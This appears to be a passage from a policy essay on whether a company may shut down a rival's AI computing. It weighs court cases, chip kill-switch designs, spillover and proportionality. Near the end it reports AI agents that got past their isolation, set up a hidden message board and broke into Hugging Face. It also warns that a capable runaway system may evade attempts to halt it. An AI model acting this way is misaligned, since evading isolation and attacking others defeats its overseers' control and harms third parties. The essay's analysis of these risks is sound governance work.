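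Camden may not have said all this. The famous version of his judgment did not appear until 1781, and Lincoln's Inn, one of London's societies of barristers, points out that two manuscript reports from nearer the time of the case do not include his most celebrated remarks. If those reports are more accurate, someone else may have written the rule's best-known wording.

### The steel mills

The US Supreme Court dealt with a much larger intrusion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), though President Truman had tried to make it mild. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

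Truman's order to seize the steel mills, which FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* reproduces along with the judges' opinions, left the existing managers in place unless Sawyer decided otherwise. The companies could keep paying dividends. Truman reported to Congress the next morning, and the government said the owners could recover full compensation if the seizure was unlawful. Chief Justice Vinson, who would have upheld the order, described it as "temporary possession".

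Six of the nine justices ruled against Truman. Justice Black, writing for the Court, said the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He did not weigh the mill owners' losses against the danger of a steel shortage. Two statutes let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. It called one statute's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. A company that halted another's AI project because it thought regulators were too slow would be making much the same complaint.

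Justice Jackson agreed with the result and added an opinion that lawyers still use to sort presidential acts into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is likely to depend more on events than on theory.
- If the act goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is at its weakest, and he can rely only on whatever the Constitution gives him alone.

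Jackson put the seizure in the weakest category of presidential power because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and shortages. The categories don't depend on how mild the president's action is, so if Congress has ruled out seizures, a two-day seizure falls in the same category as a two-year one.

A company's position differs from a president's because it has no constitutional powers to fall back on. But Act B would be close to Jackson's weakest category, because most countries already forbid breaking into other people's computers, so the company couldn't claim that legislators had left the matter open.

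The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 also let a president seek a pause in a dangerous strike by appointing a board of inquiry and then asking a court to forbid the strike for 80 days. Truman had instead sent the dispute to a wage board, and the union had put off its strike for 99 days. The government argued that this satisfied the substance of the act. Justice Clark replied that even if it did, the act did not authorise a seizure. By the same reasoning, a company could set up its own careful review, with a longer waiting period than any regulator would require, and still have no legal power to turn off the cluster afterwards.

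The justices in the majority agreed on the result but differed on when a president may act alone. According to Louis Fisher's encyclopedia entry on the case, only Black and Justice Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. Clark thought that where Congress has set no procedure, a president's power to act alone depends on how grave the situation is. Justice Burton noted that the country did not face an imminent invasion or attack, and left open what a president might do if it did.

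These opinions give a little support to a company that fears another's AI project, because they suggest that a grave enough danger can sometimes justify an official in doing what no statute mentions. But that justification depends on the size of the danger, and acting modestly doesn't supply it. Clark was also discussing an elected president, whose job includes responding to national emergencies.

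Douglas and Jackson both worried about the power that would remain after the strike, a concern that would have applied even if Truman had returned the mills after a week. Douglas wrote that a kindly president was using the seizure power to raise wages, but that another might use it to prevent a raise and to regiment labour. Jackson suspected that the framers had left general emergency powers out of the Constitution because they thought such powers would "tend to kindle emergencies".

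### When a narrow target counts against a measure

In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013, the government had a statutory power, so the judges could go on to consider how it had used that power. In October 2009 the Treasury had ordered Britain's financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because it believed the bank had served companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The order also named a shipping line, but not other Iranian banks in a similar position.

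The Court held, by five votes to four, that the order was irrational and disproportionate. In the main majority judgment, Lord Sumption thought the danger the Treasury described was a general problem of international banking and would arise with any comparable Iranian bank. He reasoned that shutting out only one bank would do little to reduce the danger, and that the Treasury had not justified treating that bank differently. Lord Reed disagreed, and thought the courts should give ministers more latitude in trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

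Because the order targeted a single bank, a larger majority also held that the Treasury should have warned Bank Mellat and let it respond before making the order. The Treasury could easily have written to one bank, even though a government can't consult everyone whom a general rule might affect.

A company that defended Act B by saying it had affected only one rival would face both objections. Suppose five developers run equally dangerous projects and the company halts only its closest competitor. The other four continue, so the world may be hardly any safer, and the company has gained a month on the rival it most wanted to beat. Its defense would be much stronger if the chosen project were far more dangerous than the rest. The company would also have to explain why it gave no warning. It might argue that the rival would have moved its model to another cluster, but it would need some evidence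 of that.

In *S and Marper*, the British police had kept the DNA of people whom no court had convicted, and the government lost because the policy covered too many people. It lost *Bank Mellat* partly because the order covered too few banks. Narrowing a measure therefore helps only if its scope matches the danger.

### Activists at an airbase

Unlike the officials in these cases, the defendants in *R v Jones* held no public office. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided their appeals in 2006. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, several activists had entered or tried to enter RAF Fairford, an English airbase that American bombers were about to use. Two of them damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers. They targeted equipment, not people, and hoped to hinder a war they thought would kill many civilians. Of all the cases, theirs most resembles Act B.

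English law lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime. The activists said they were preventing the crime of aggression, which means waging an unlawful war. The Law Lords accepted that aggression was a crime under international law, but held that it was not one under domestic law and that the rule on reasonable force covered only domestic crimes. The activists therefore lost this defence before anyone had to decide how much force was reasonable.

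Lord Hoffmann discussed the question anyway. He thought the activists should be judged as citizens of a democracy with its own police and courts, not as if each were the sheriff in a Western with no other lawman in town. In a working state, someone who expects a crime should normally call the authorities, and may use force only in an emergency that leaves no time for that. The activists' sincere belief that the state was in the wrong made no difference, because people don't gain a right to use force by failing to persuade the authorities.

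In his account, restraint mattered at sentencing. He described an understanding between protesters who break the law and the officials who enforce it. The protesters avoid excessive damage and accept their punishment, and in return the courts consider their motives when sentencing them. On this approach, an engineer who disabled a cluster gently and then turned herself in might get a lighter sentence, but a court would still convict her.

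Hoffmann was cautious partly because the activists wanted a criminal court to judge the government's decision to go to war. A company that halted another company's project would not be asking a court for anything so awkward. But his main point was about who should use force when a state is able to, and it applies to Act B at least as well as to the airbase, since the company presumably has lawyers and could probably contact a regulator.

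### A judge's permission to enter other people's computers

The best legal evidence for the graduated view comes from operations against malware, software that criminals and spies secretly install on other people's machines. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers whom the department linked to the Chinese government had used it to steal information, and many of the computers' owners didn't know it was there.

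French police and Sekoia, a French security company, had found a way to send infected machines a command that made the PlugX malware delete itself. Before using the command, the FBI tested it to make sure it did not affect the machines' normal functions or collect the owners' files. The FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024, and arranged for internet providers to notify the owners. The last warrant expired in early January 2025.

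The FBI deleted PlugX from thousands of other people's computers without asking the owners first, and the only new permission it needed was a judge's. The court could issue the warrants without a new statute because a general rule of criminal procedure, in force since 2016, covers remote searches of hacked computers in several parts of the country. The operation's narrowness probably made the warrants easier to get, since a judge has to accept much less to approve deleting one program with a tested command than to approve taking the computers away.

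In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government take over the servers that controlled a malware network called Coreflood. The government could then tell infected machines to stop running the program, but it had to repeat the command because the program started again whenever someone restarted the machine. To take the further step of removing Coreflood permanently, the FBI asked the owners for written consent. The FBI no longer always asks owners before deleting malware, as the later PlugX operation shows.

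Private companies have obtained similar help from courts. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia to cut off 277 internet domains that criminals were using to control Waledac, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's command). The court granted a temporary order before the operators knew about the case. In March 2011 Microsoft won an order under existing law against another botnet, Rustock, and took servers from hosting companies in several American cities with the help of US marshals.

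American law fits the graduated view almost exactly, because such orders require less procedure when they are short. A federal court may grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before a hearing. The order lasts at most 14 days, and the court may normally extend it once for the same period. Anything longer requires the other side's consent or a hearing. A company could therefore get at most 28 days of Act B on its own evidence, and would need its rival's consent or a hearing for the last two days.

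Microsoft still needed a judge's approval and a legal claim to act against botnets. It had several claims, because the botnets attacked its customers and misused its trademarks. A company that merely feared what a rival might build would have to persuade a court that the fear amounted to a legal wrong, which could be difficult if the rival was breaking no rule. The owners of infected computers were also victims, and most would have been glad to lose the malware, whereas the owner of an AI cluster wants it to keep running.

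A judge's approval doesn't guarantee that a measure stays narrow either. In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of more than twenty domains belonging to No-IP, a company that helps people reach computers whose addresses keep changing. Microsoft meant to filter out criminals using the service and let everyone else through. Its systems couldn't handle the traffic, and No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost their connections. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled the case. The result was much like that in *Yıldırım*, except that No-IP could challenge the order in court and the court could hold Microsoft to its terms.

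### Legal permission and moral permission

Courts do treat smaller acts more leniently. They may approve them faster, on one side's evidence and through a single judge, and may later award lower damages or pass lighter sentences. But in none of these cases did a court accept that an act was lawful because it was small. The malware operations fit the version of the graduated view in which a smaller act needs approval from someone of lower rank, but they do not support the version in which it needs no approval.

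The cases may make the law look stricter than it is in practice, because the mildest intrusions rarely produce a judgment. Hardly anyone sues over trampled grass, and a prosecutor may ignore a trespass that did no harm. If the company disabled a rival's cluster for ten minutes to stop an obvious malfunction, the rival might well be grateful. But that would only be tolerance, which the rival could withdraw the next time.

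What courts allow does not settle what is right, because some of the judges' reasons apply only to judges. Camden would not add safeguards to an unlawful power because that was Parliament's job. That is a reason for how a court should act, but it does not establish whether the company acted wrongly. A reductivist could therefore agree with all these judgments and still believe that some unlawful shutdown would be justified.

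Other reasons carry over more easily. The Strasbourg judges' demand for foreseeable rules resembles Yudkowsky's case for predictable force, and Hoffmann's objection to private sheriffs applies to any company that enforces its own idea of safety, however sincerely. Supporters of the authority-first view can reasonably say that these lessons come from legal experience, but the judgments don't prove the view right in every case. Most of them concern officials who could have gone to a legislature, and none concerns a danger that might kill everyone before the legislature met.

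Jackson and Douglas both mention that Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court review his detention, during the Civil War, and that Congress later ratified the suspension. This can be read equally well as evidence that a leader may rightly act first and obtain authority later, or that Lincoln lacked some necessary authority until Congress supplied it. A company might hope for similar approval, but it would have to carry out Act B without knowing whether that approval would ever come.

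## Whether disabling hardware can be both narrow and effective

It is uncertain whether anyone could carry out Act B as described, with one rival cluster shut down for 30 days, no losses for anyone else, and a slightly safer world. If the company disables only one cluster, other developers will continue, and the rival might rent machines elsewhere. To halt AI development altogether, the company would probably have to control most of the world's advanced chips for years, which would not be narrow.

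Whether disabling hardware can be both narrow and effective matters to the argument about authority because the company asks people to excuse Act B as small and to welcome it as helping to prevent a disaster. If small acts don't prevent disasters, Act B fails the suitability step of the proportionality test. A larger act might pass that step, but the company could no longer defend it by appealing to its own restraint.

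### Six places to stop a computer

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for one of them, a chip that stops working unless someone keeps approving its use. The table draws on both papers and adds the simplest method, cutting the power.

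| Where the stop happens | Who controls it | Narrowest target | How to undo it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Chipmakers, and governments that control exports | One buyer, and only for chips it doesn't have yet | Resume sales | In use |
| Cloud access | The cloud provider | One customer's account | Restore the account | In use |
| Power | The data centre's operator | A single server | Plug it back in | In use |
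| Legal licences for training | Governments | One developer or training run | Grant the licence | Partly in use, as reporting duties |
| Firmware | The chipmaker, usually with the owner's cooperation | One chip, in some designs | Issue a new licence or update | Needs development |
| Built-in off-switches | Whoever holds the signing keys | One chip | Issue a new licence, unless the keys no longer exist | Needs years of development |

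Suspending a customer's cloud access is the closest existing thing to Act B. A cloud provider rents out computers in its own data centres, and it can suspend one customer without affecting the others. Ansari considers this deployable now, and providers already do it. But the customer may move to a provider in another country, and the method doesn't work on a developer that owns its machines.

Legal licences depend on a threshold, usually the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari lists several ways around such thresholds, including training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or staying below the limit in training and letting the finished model do more computing each time someone uses it.

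Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already checks for a valid signature on its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip. Petrie had earlier proposed building an off-switch on existing security hardware of this kind because that would be the quickest route. He accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might defeat the switch at a single weak point. Ansari takes a similar but less drastic scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU whose licence had run out would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

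Petrie's newer design puts thousands of small circuits on each chip, and each of them controls some essential part of the chip's work. It runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its part of the work.
2. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner will probably pass on to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
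4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks its part of the work again.

Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100. To run the chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them.

The authoriser disables these chips by ceasing to issue the licences they need to run. Petrie rejected sending an "off" signal instead, because it can't reliably reach chips that someone has shielded, disconnected from the internet and hidden. The authoriser could withhold licences from one cluster for 30 days and then start issuing them again, which is exactly Act B. But it could do so only because every chip of that design, anywhere in the world, already needed its permission to run. The narrow shutdown would be a by-product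 of Act C, the lasting ability to disable any cluster anywhere.

The design could also stop more chips than intended. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, all the chips would stop for good, so Petrie recommends backups in several places. He also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down honest users, but a halt might then take days to begin.

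Petrie leaves open who should decide which chips may run, and gives domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement as examples. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to let one party hold so much leverage over their computers. Ansari also reports estimates that chips with such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

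The three methods that work today are precise and easy to reverse, but they are available only to those who already do business with the rival, such as its supplier, its cloud provider or the operator of its data centre. Some developers rent computing from firms that build competing models, and such a firm could suspend its rival's account. A company with no such relationship would have to break in, and it could not be sure that the damage would stop at one cluster or that the machines would work again afterwards.

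### What Nvidia says it can switch off

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia for documents about alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned a possible backdoor, meaning a secret way in. On 6 August 2025 the Croatian news site tportal reported the reply from David Reber, Nvidia's head of information security.

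In the Nvidia blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system.

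Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny having a kill switch, since Chinese customers would hardly want chips that an American firm could turn off. But Reber's argument about hackers counts against even a company that promises to use its switch sparingly, because someone who stole the switch would not have made that promise. Reber also notes that hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars contain Nvidia GPUs, so a weakness common to many of its products could endanger people who have nothing to do with AI development.

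Nvidia later repeated the denial in a statement quoted by the technology site Wccftech, saying that no feature of its GPUs allows Nvidia "or a remote actor" to disable them. It also said that its new software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs could read data from them but not change how they worked.

By late 2026 Nvidia had gone much further in locating chips. On 30 November it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify where their chips are. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It had been largely optional until the announcement, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* (2026).

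Congress was moving the same way. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The chip industry's trade association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence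 package, which had not yet passed.

None of this gives Nvidia the power to disable chips. In the November 2026 column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) found no widely documented case of a major chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips already in use because of an export violation. Sharma also speculates, without offering evidence, that the next generation of chips may contain hidden kill switches.

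Location tracking supplies part of what a shutdown would need. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that authorities have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. A chipmaker that has located most of the world's AI chips to catch smugglers is closer to being able to carry out Act C, even if it has no wish to go further.

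### How a narrow measure spreads

Spillover is harm that a halting action does to people or systems it wasn't aimed at. The US government's order of June 2026 caused a great deal of spillover, although it covered only two models and one category of user.

As Perez recounts, Anthropic had released its most capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a limited number of cyber-defence teams and infrastructure companies could use it. Claude Fable 5, available to the public from 9 June, was the same model with classifiers that detected requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and sent them to a weaker model.

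On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. That was hardly enough time to build a way to check users' nationality, so everyone lost access to both models.

The government eased its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass that had worried the government. Americans had lost Fable for more than two weeks, although the order did not cover them. The order was fairly narrow, but Anthropic had no equally narrow way to comply with it. A company carrying out Act B could more easily cut off people it did not mean to affect, because it would know less about its rival's users than Anthropic knew about its own.

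The episode is mixed evidence about effectiveness. Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, the order cut off large numbers of legitimate users while malicious users could switch to another product. But the halt lasted less than three weeks and ended with a repair to the fault that had prompted it. This was possible because the fault was known and the developer was willing to fix it. A rival whose cluster has just been disabled may be less willing to cooperate.

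Data centres create a similar problem, since many customers may share one building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study of how countries could check on one another's AI work, warns that unplugging a whole data centre would harm users doing important work unrelated to AI. The operator can avoid this by unplugging only particular chips or servers, but an outsider would first have to learn which servers belonged to whom.

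Private actors have disabled other people's hardware before. In 2017, malware called BrickerBot broke poorly secured devices such as internet cameras and routers. Someone who claimed to have written it said he wanted to keep criminals from recruiting the devices into botnets. His aim was arguably public-spirited, but people who had merely left a factory password unchanged lost their equipment. An attack through a common weakness can reach every machine that has it, including machines that would never have been used to cause harm.

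A company can also cause serious spillover by switching off something it owns. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered his company SpaceX to cut coverage by Starlink, its satellite internet service, over parts of Ukraine in late September 2022. According to the report, Ukrainian troops lost their connections during an offensive to retake territory. A SpaceX spokesperson suggested that the report was inaccurate. If the report is right, the cut was more like Act A than Act B, because SpaceX didn't break into anything and could restore the service at any time. But restoring the service may not undo the harm to a soldier who lost contact with his unit for an hour.

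These cases don't prove that every shutdown spills over. The FBI, for example, deleted PlugX with a command it had tested beforehand. The courts' treatment of collateral website blocking suggests that a company could not defend careless spillover by calling it a side effect. To keep Act B narrow, the company would need detailed knowledge of the rival's cluster, and the rival is the party least likely to provide it.

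### How much time Act B would buy

Even a perfectly clean shutdown might not gain much time. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would gain little, and simple arithmetic supports this.

Let the rival's cluster hold 5 per cent of the world's frontier computing, meaning the chips that developers use for the most advanced models. Turning it off for 30 days costs the world

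0.05 × 30 = 1.5 days

of its total frontier computing, or about 0.4 per cent of a year's worth.

Growth would soon replace the missing chips. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the amount of AI computing will increase tenfold in two years, which is about 10 per cent a month. If the other 95 per cent grows at that rate, the total returns to its old level after

24 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.53 months,

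or about 16 days. The rival's cluster would be only halfway through its shutdown, and the world would already be doing as much frontier computing as it did the day before the shutdown began.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from a larger, permanent ban. If the ban excluded developers with a share *s* of frontier computing, and everyone else's computing kept growing at the same rate, the world's total would be 24 × log₁₀(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) months behind where it would otherwise be.

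| Share of frontier computing excluded for good | Delay to the world's total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16 days |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 90% | 2 years |
| 99% | 4 years |

The actual delays would probably be shorter, since other developers could buy the chips that the excluded ones would have bought, and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the chips they had. Even a ban on half the world's frontier computing might therefore delay progress by only a few months, and it would affect many developers whom nobody had accused of recklessness.

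The calculation is a little unfair to the company, because it treats all computing as equally dangerous. If the rival is the only developer close to building something catastrophic, its lead over other developers matters far more than its share of the world's chips. Act B would then delay the catastrophe by 30 days or by the rival's lead over the next reckless developer, whichever is shorter. If the lead is six months, the world gains the full 30 days, but if it is ten days, the world gains only ten before a different developer causes the disaster.

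The rival would also try to work around the shutdown. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so the rival would lose time but keep most of its progress. If it could quickly move the work to a rented cluster half the size, it would do 15 days' work during the 30-day shutdown and be delayed by only 15 days.

Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can split its work among several others. Splitting a single large training run is harder. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. The largest models are far bigger, so the biggest projects may still find it difficult to do without a large cluster. This makes Act B more likely to be effective, though methods for training across distant machines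 are improving quickly.

The company also has to disable the right machines. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restricting training a model and restricting its use once trained. If the rival has already finished the dangerous model and keeps a copy elsewhere, turning off the training cluster delays the next model but leaves the dangerous one running.

### What a lasting halt would take

Under Yudkowsky's earlier condition, melting the world's GPUs would count as a pivotal act only if AI development stayed suspended "indefinitely pending an unlock". Someone would have to decide when to unlock it and be able to hold back every developer until then. In this picture, the effective act is Act C, used continuously.

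Barnett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at what a halt would require in practice. They assess five plans, including a twenty-year treaty ban on superintelligence and a strategy in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from building dangerous AI. All five need substantial control over computing, whether through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Most also depend on some technology that has no working prototype yet.

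These ratings are preliminary, and they aren't fully independent support for Yudkowsky, since all three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. But the basic point doesn't depend on the ratings. If chips are plentiful and developers can move their work, a halt that covers only some of the chips will let work continue on the others.

One of the five plans, a moratorium on chip production, makes it harder to say what "narrow" means. Governments would halt production of new AI chips but could leave existing ones running. Only a few dozen highly advanced factories make such chips, and rival states could easily check that those factories had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough, perhaps even without controls on existing chips.

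The number of buildings an act touches is a poor guide to how much authority it needs. A moratorium might look narrower than disabling every large data centre, because it has few targets and switches off nobody's cluster. But it would affect everyone who wanted to buy an AI chip, and it would have to last for years. A company that disabled a single crucial factory could also claim to have acted narrowly, and that would be just as misleading.

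Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' international authority over AI development. They argue that targeted oversight now could avoid much more intrusive control later, when dangerous systems are already in use. Their argument supports early action by public bodies. A company that tried to halt AI development by itself would need much the same control over chips, but it would have no treaty or governments behind it.

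Even that control might come too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses an "Off Switch" for AI, lists among its open questions how far AI could spread before such a switch stopped being feasible. If powerful models were running on ordinary computers around the world, controlling the largest clusters would not be enough.

If the company's aim is to slow AI development in general, disabling hardware mostly can't be both narrow and effective. Act B is small enough to excuse but would delay development very little. The acts that would delay it by years require a power over other people's hardware that resembles a government's. An act of middling size, such as excluding half the world's frontier computing, has both problems to some degree.

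### One runaway system on known machines

The company may have a much smaller aim, such as stopping a single attack. Suppose a rival's AI has escaped its developer's control and is attacking hospitals from 2,000 chips in one known building. Turning off those chips would end the attack if the system wasn't running anywhere else. It would not noticeably slow AI development, because the chips are a tiny fraction of the world's computing power.

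A narrow act can be fully effective in this case because the danger comes from one running system. The company doesn't have to stop other developers or keep the machines off indefinitely. The shutdown may not need to last 30 days if the rival can find and repair the fault in two. It also easily passes the suitability test, which is harder for Act B to pass when its purpose is to delay a whole field.

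The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes close to being a case where disabling hardware could be both narrow and effective, though it may not fully qualify. According to Perez, the 700 agents that broke in came from a group of about 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, but that had found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. Because one company was responsible for all the agents, a single targeted stop might in principle have dealt with them.

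But nobody outside OpenAI would have known which hardware to disable. Hugging Face didn't know the source of the intrusion, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. During that time, a company carrying out Act B could easily have disabled the wrong cluster and left the agents running. Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it could stop them itself, so no rival needed to disable hardware in its data centre.

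The counter-case therefore depends on several facts. The company must know which machines the system is running on, and there must be no working copy elsewhere. The rival must also be unable or unwilling to turn the machines off, and so must the building's operator, who could unplug them. These conditions could all hold at once, for example if the system had locked its developers out and the building's operator refused to believe them. But that would be an unusual emergency, and a company that had prepared for Act B because it feared a careless competitor would more often face the slower kind of danger.

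Perez warns that stopping a system in one place may leave it running elsewhere, and that a sufficiently capable system may find ways around attempts to halt it. The company would therefore do best to act before the system has had a chance to spread, but that is also when the company will have the least evidence that the system is out of control. If it waits until nobody could reasonably doubt the danger, the system may already be running on machines in several countries, and shutting down one cluster would no longer stop it.

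## Whether milder means remain and how the harm is weighed

Assume that a law allows Act B, the 30-day shutdown of one rival cluster, that its aim is to prevent a disaster, and that it has some chance of helping. Act B then passes the first three steps of the proportionality test, but the company still has to satisfy the necessity and balance steps. A narrow act should have its best chance at these two steps, because both concern how much harm an act does.

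### When a milder means counts

A much-cited version of the necessity step comes from *R v Oakes*, a 1986 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. Police had caught David Oakes with a small quantity of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone who possessed drugs meant to sell them. The Court said that a measure limiting a right should impair it "as little as possible". The Court didn't need this rule to decide the case. The presumption had already failed the suitability step, because having a small amount of a drug doesn't suggest that someone means to sell it.

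In *Necessity*, Barak (2012) quotes the Israeli Supreme Court's comparison of a legislator's options to a staircase, with the mildest measure on the lowest step. The legislator should start there and stop at the first step that achieves the purpose. One of Barak's examples is a German ban on sweets made mostly of puffed rice that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers just as well. By the same reasoning, a company worried about a rival's project would probably start with a phone call.

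The rule is weak because a milder means counts only if it works as well, and milder means seldom do. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, notes that even the German label falls short, since some shoppers don't read labels. Barak requires an alternative to match the original measure in intensity and efficiency without adding costs. Bilchitz thinks that, by this standard, the German court was wrong to strike down the ban. Act B would also pass easily, because a letter to the rival doesn't turn off a cluster, and a complaint to a regulator may not either.

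Barak considers less effective alternatives only at the balancing step. In *Beit Sourik* (2004), his court reviewed the route of Israel's separation barrier near Jerusalem. The chosen route passed the necessity step because no route easier on the local villagers would have given the army the same security. Much of it then failed the balancing step because the small gain in security did not justify cutting the villagers off from so much of their farmland.

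A looser rule has the opposite problem, because hardly any law would survive if every slightly milder alternative counted. The American judge Harry Blackmun remarked that a judge would have to be unimaginative not to think of something slightly less restrictive in almost any case. Bilchitz worries that courts will use the strict version when they want to save a measure and the loose one when they want to strike it down. He prefers a moderate version, under which courts count alternatives that substantially achieve the aim and then compare what each option achieves with the harm it does.

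The result also depends on how the company describes its aim. If the aim is to delay the rival's training run by 30 days, only something that stops the run will achieve it. If the aim is instead to keep the rival from releasing an untested model, an agreement to let outsiders test it first would work as well and harm the rival much less.

The company might object that some alternatives are unavailable in practice because the regulator has no staff who understand large AI models. South Africa made a similar argument in *S v Williams*, when it defended whipping juvenile offenders by saying it lacked the facilities for other sentences. The Constitutional Court accepted that it had to consider what was available in practice, but said the state should make resources available, and ruled against whipping. A company that has enough engineers to carry out Act B could lend some of them to the regulator.

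Courts also differ on who has to prove that a milder means would fail. In *Makwanyane*, the case that ended the death penalty in South Africa, the state had to prove that life imprisonment would not serve its purposes as well, and it couldn't. Some Israeli judges have required the person who challenges a law to identify a specific, less harmful alternative. They presume that a law of parliament is constitutional, and other courts have deferred to legislatures for similar reasons. A company that acts alone has no elected body behind it, so it can't claim that presumption and should have to prove that milder means would fail.

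### Trading risk against harm

On some accounts of self-defence, a defender may have to choose a milder option even if it works less well. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Lazar argues that a more harmful option is necessary only if it reduces the danger to the victims by enough to justify the extra harm. He judges this by what a reasonable person would conclude from the defender's evidence. He also gives harm to a culpable attacker less moral weight than the same harm to a bystander. A month lost by a reckless developer would therefore matter less than a month lost by a hospital that rents time on the cluster.

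The just war rule of last resort, by contrast, requires states to try peaceful means that have a reasonable chance of success, even if war would be more reliable. Walzer has pointed out that nobody literally reaches the last resort, because a government can always hold one more meeting or send one more note. Most just war theorists therefore require only reasonable attempts.

Suppose that a warning letter has a 60 per cent chance of preventing some harm, and Act B has a 90 per cent chance.

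- On Barak's rule, the letter doesn't count as an alternative because it is less reliable.
- Under the rule of last resort, the company has to send the letter first, because 60 per cent is a reasonable chance.
- On Lazar's account, it depends what the other 30 percentage points are worth. If the harm is a day's disruption at a bank, they don't justify closing a cluster for a month. If the harm is a thousand deaths, they are worth 300 lives in expectation, and Act B may well be necessary.

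It is usually right to send the letter first and carry out Act B only if the letter fails, but not if the delay is dangerous or the letter gives the rival time to hide its model.

Lazar's account probably describes most people's judgments better than Barak's rule does, but it demands less restraint as the danger grows. If a billion people might die, an option that is one percentage point less reliable gives up ten million lives in expectation. A company that believes the danger is that great will rarely find a milder means good enough.

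### What the company could do first

The company has at least six milder options. The times in the table are rough guesses for a company that already has its evidence ready.

| Option | What it needs | How fast it is | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the rival | A contact there, and evidence the company is willing to share | Hours | The rival may disagree, or move its model out of reach |
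| Publish the evidence | Evidence that outsiders can check | Days | Readers may distrust a competitor, and the details may help someone else build the same thing |
| Report to a regulator | A regulator with power over the project | Days with emergency powers, otherwise months | Few regulators can halt an AI system |
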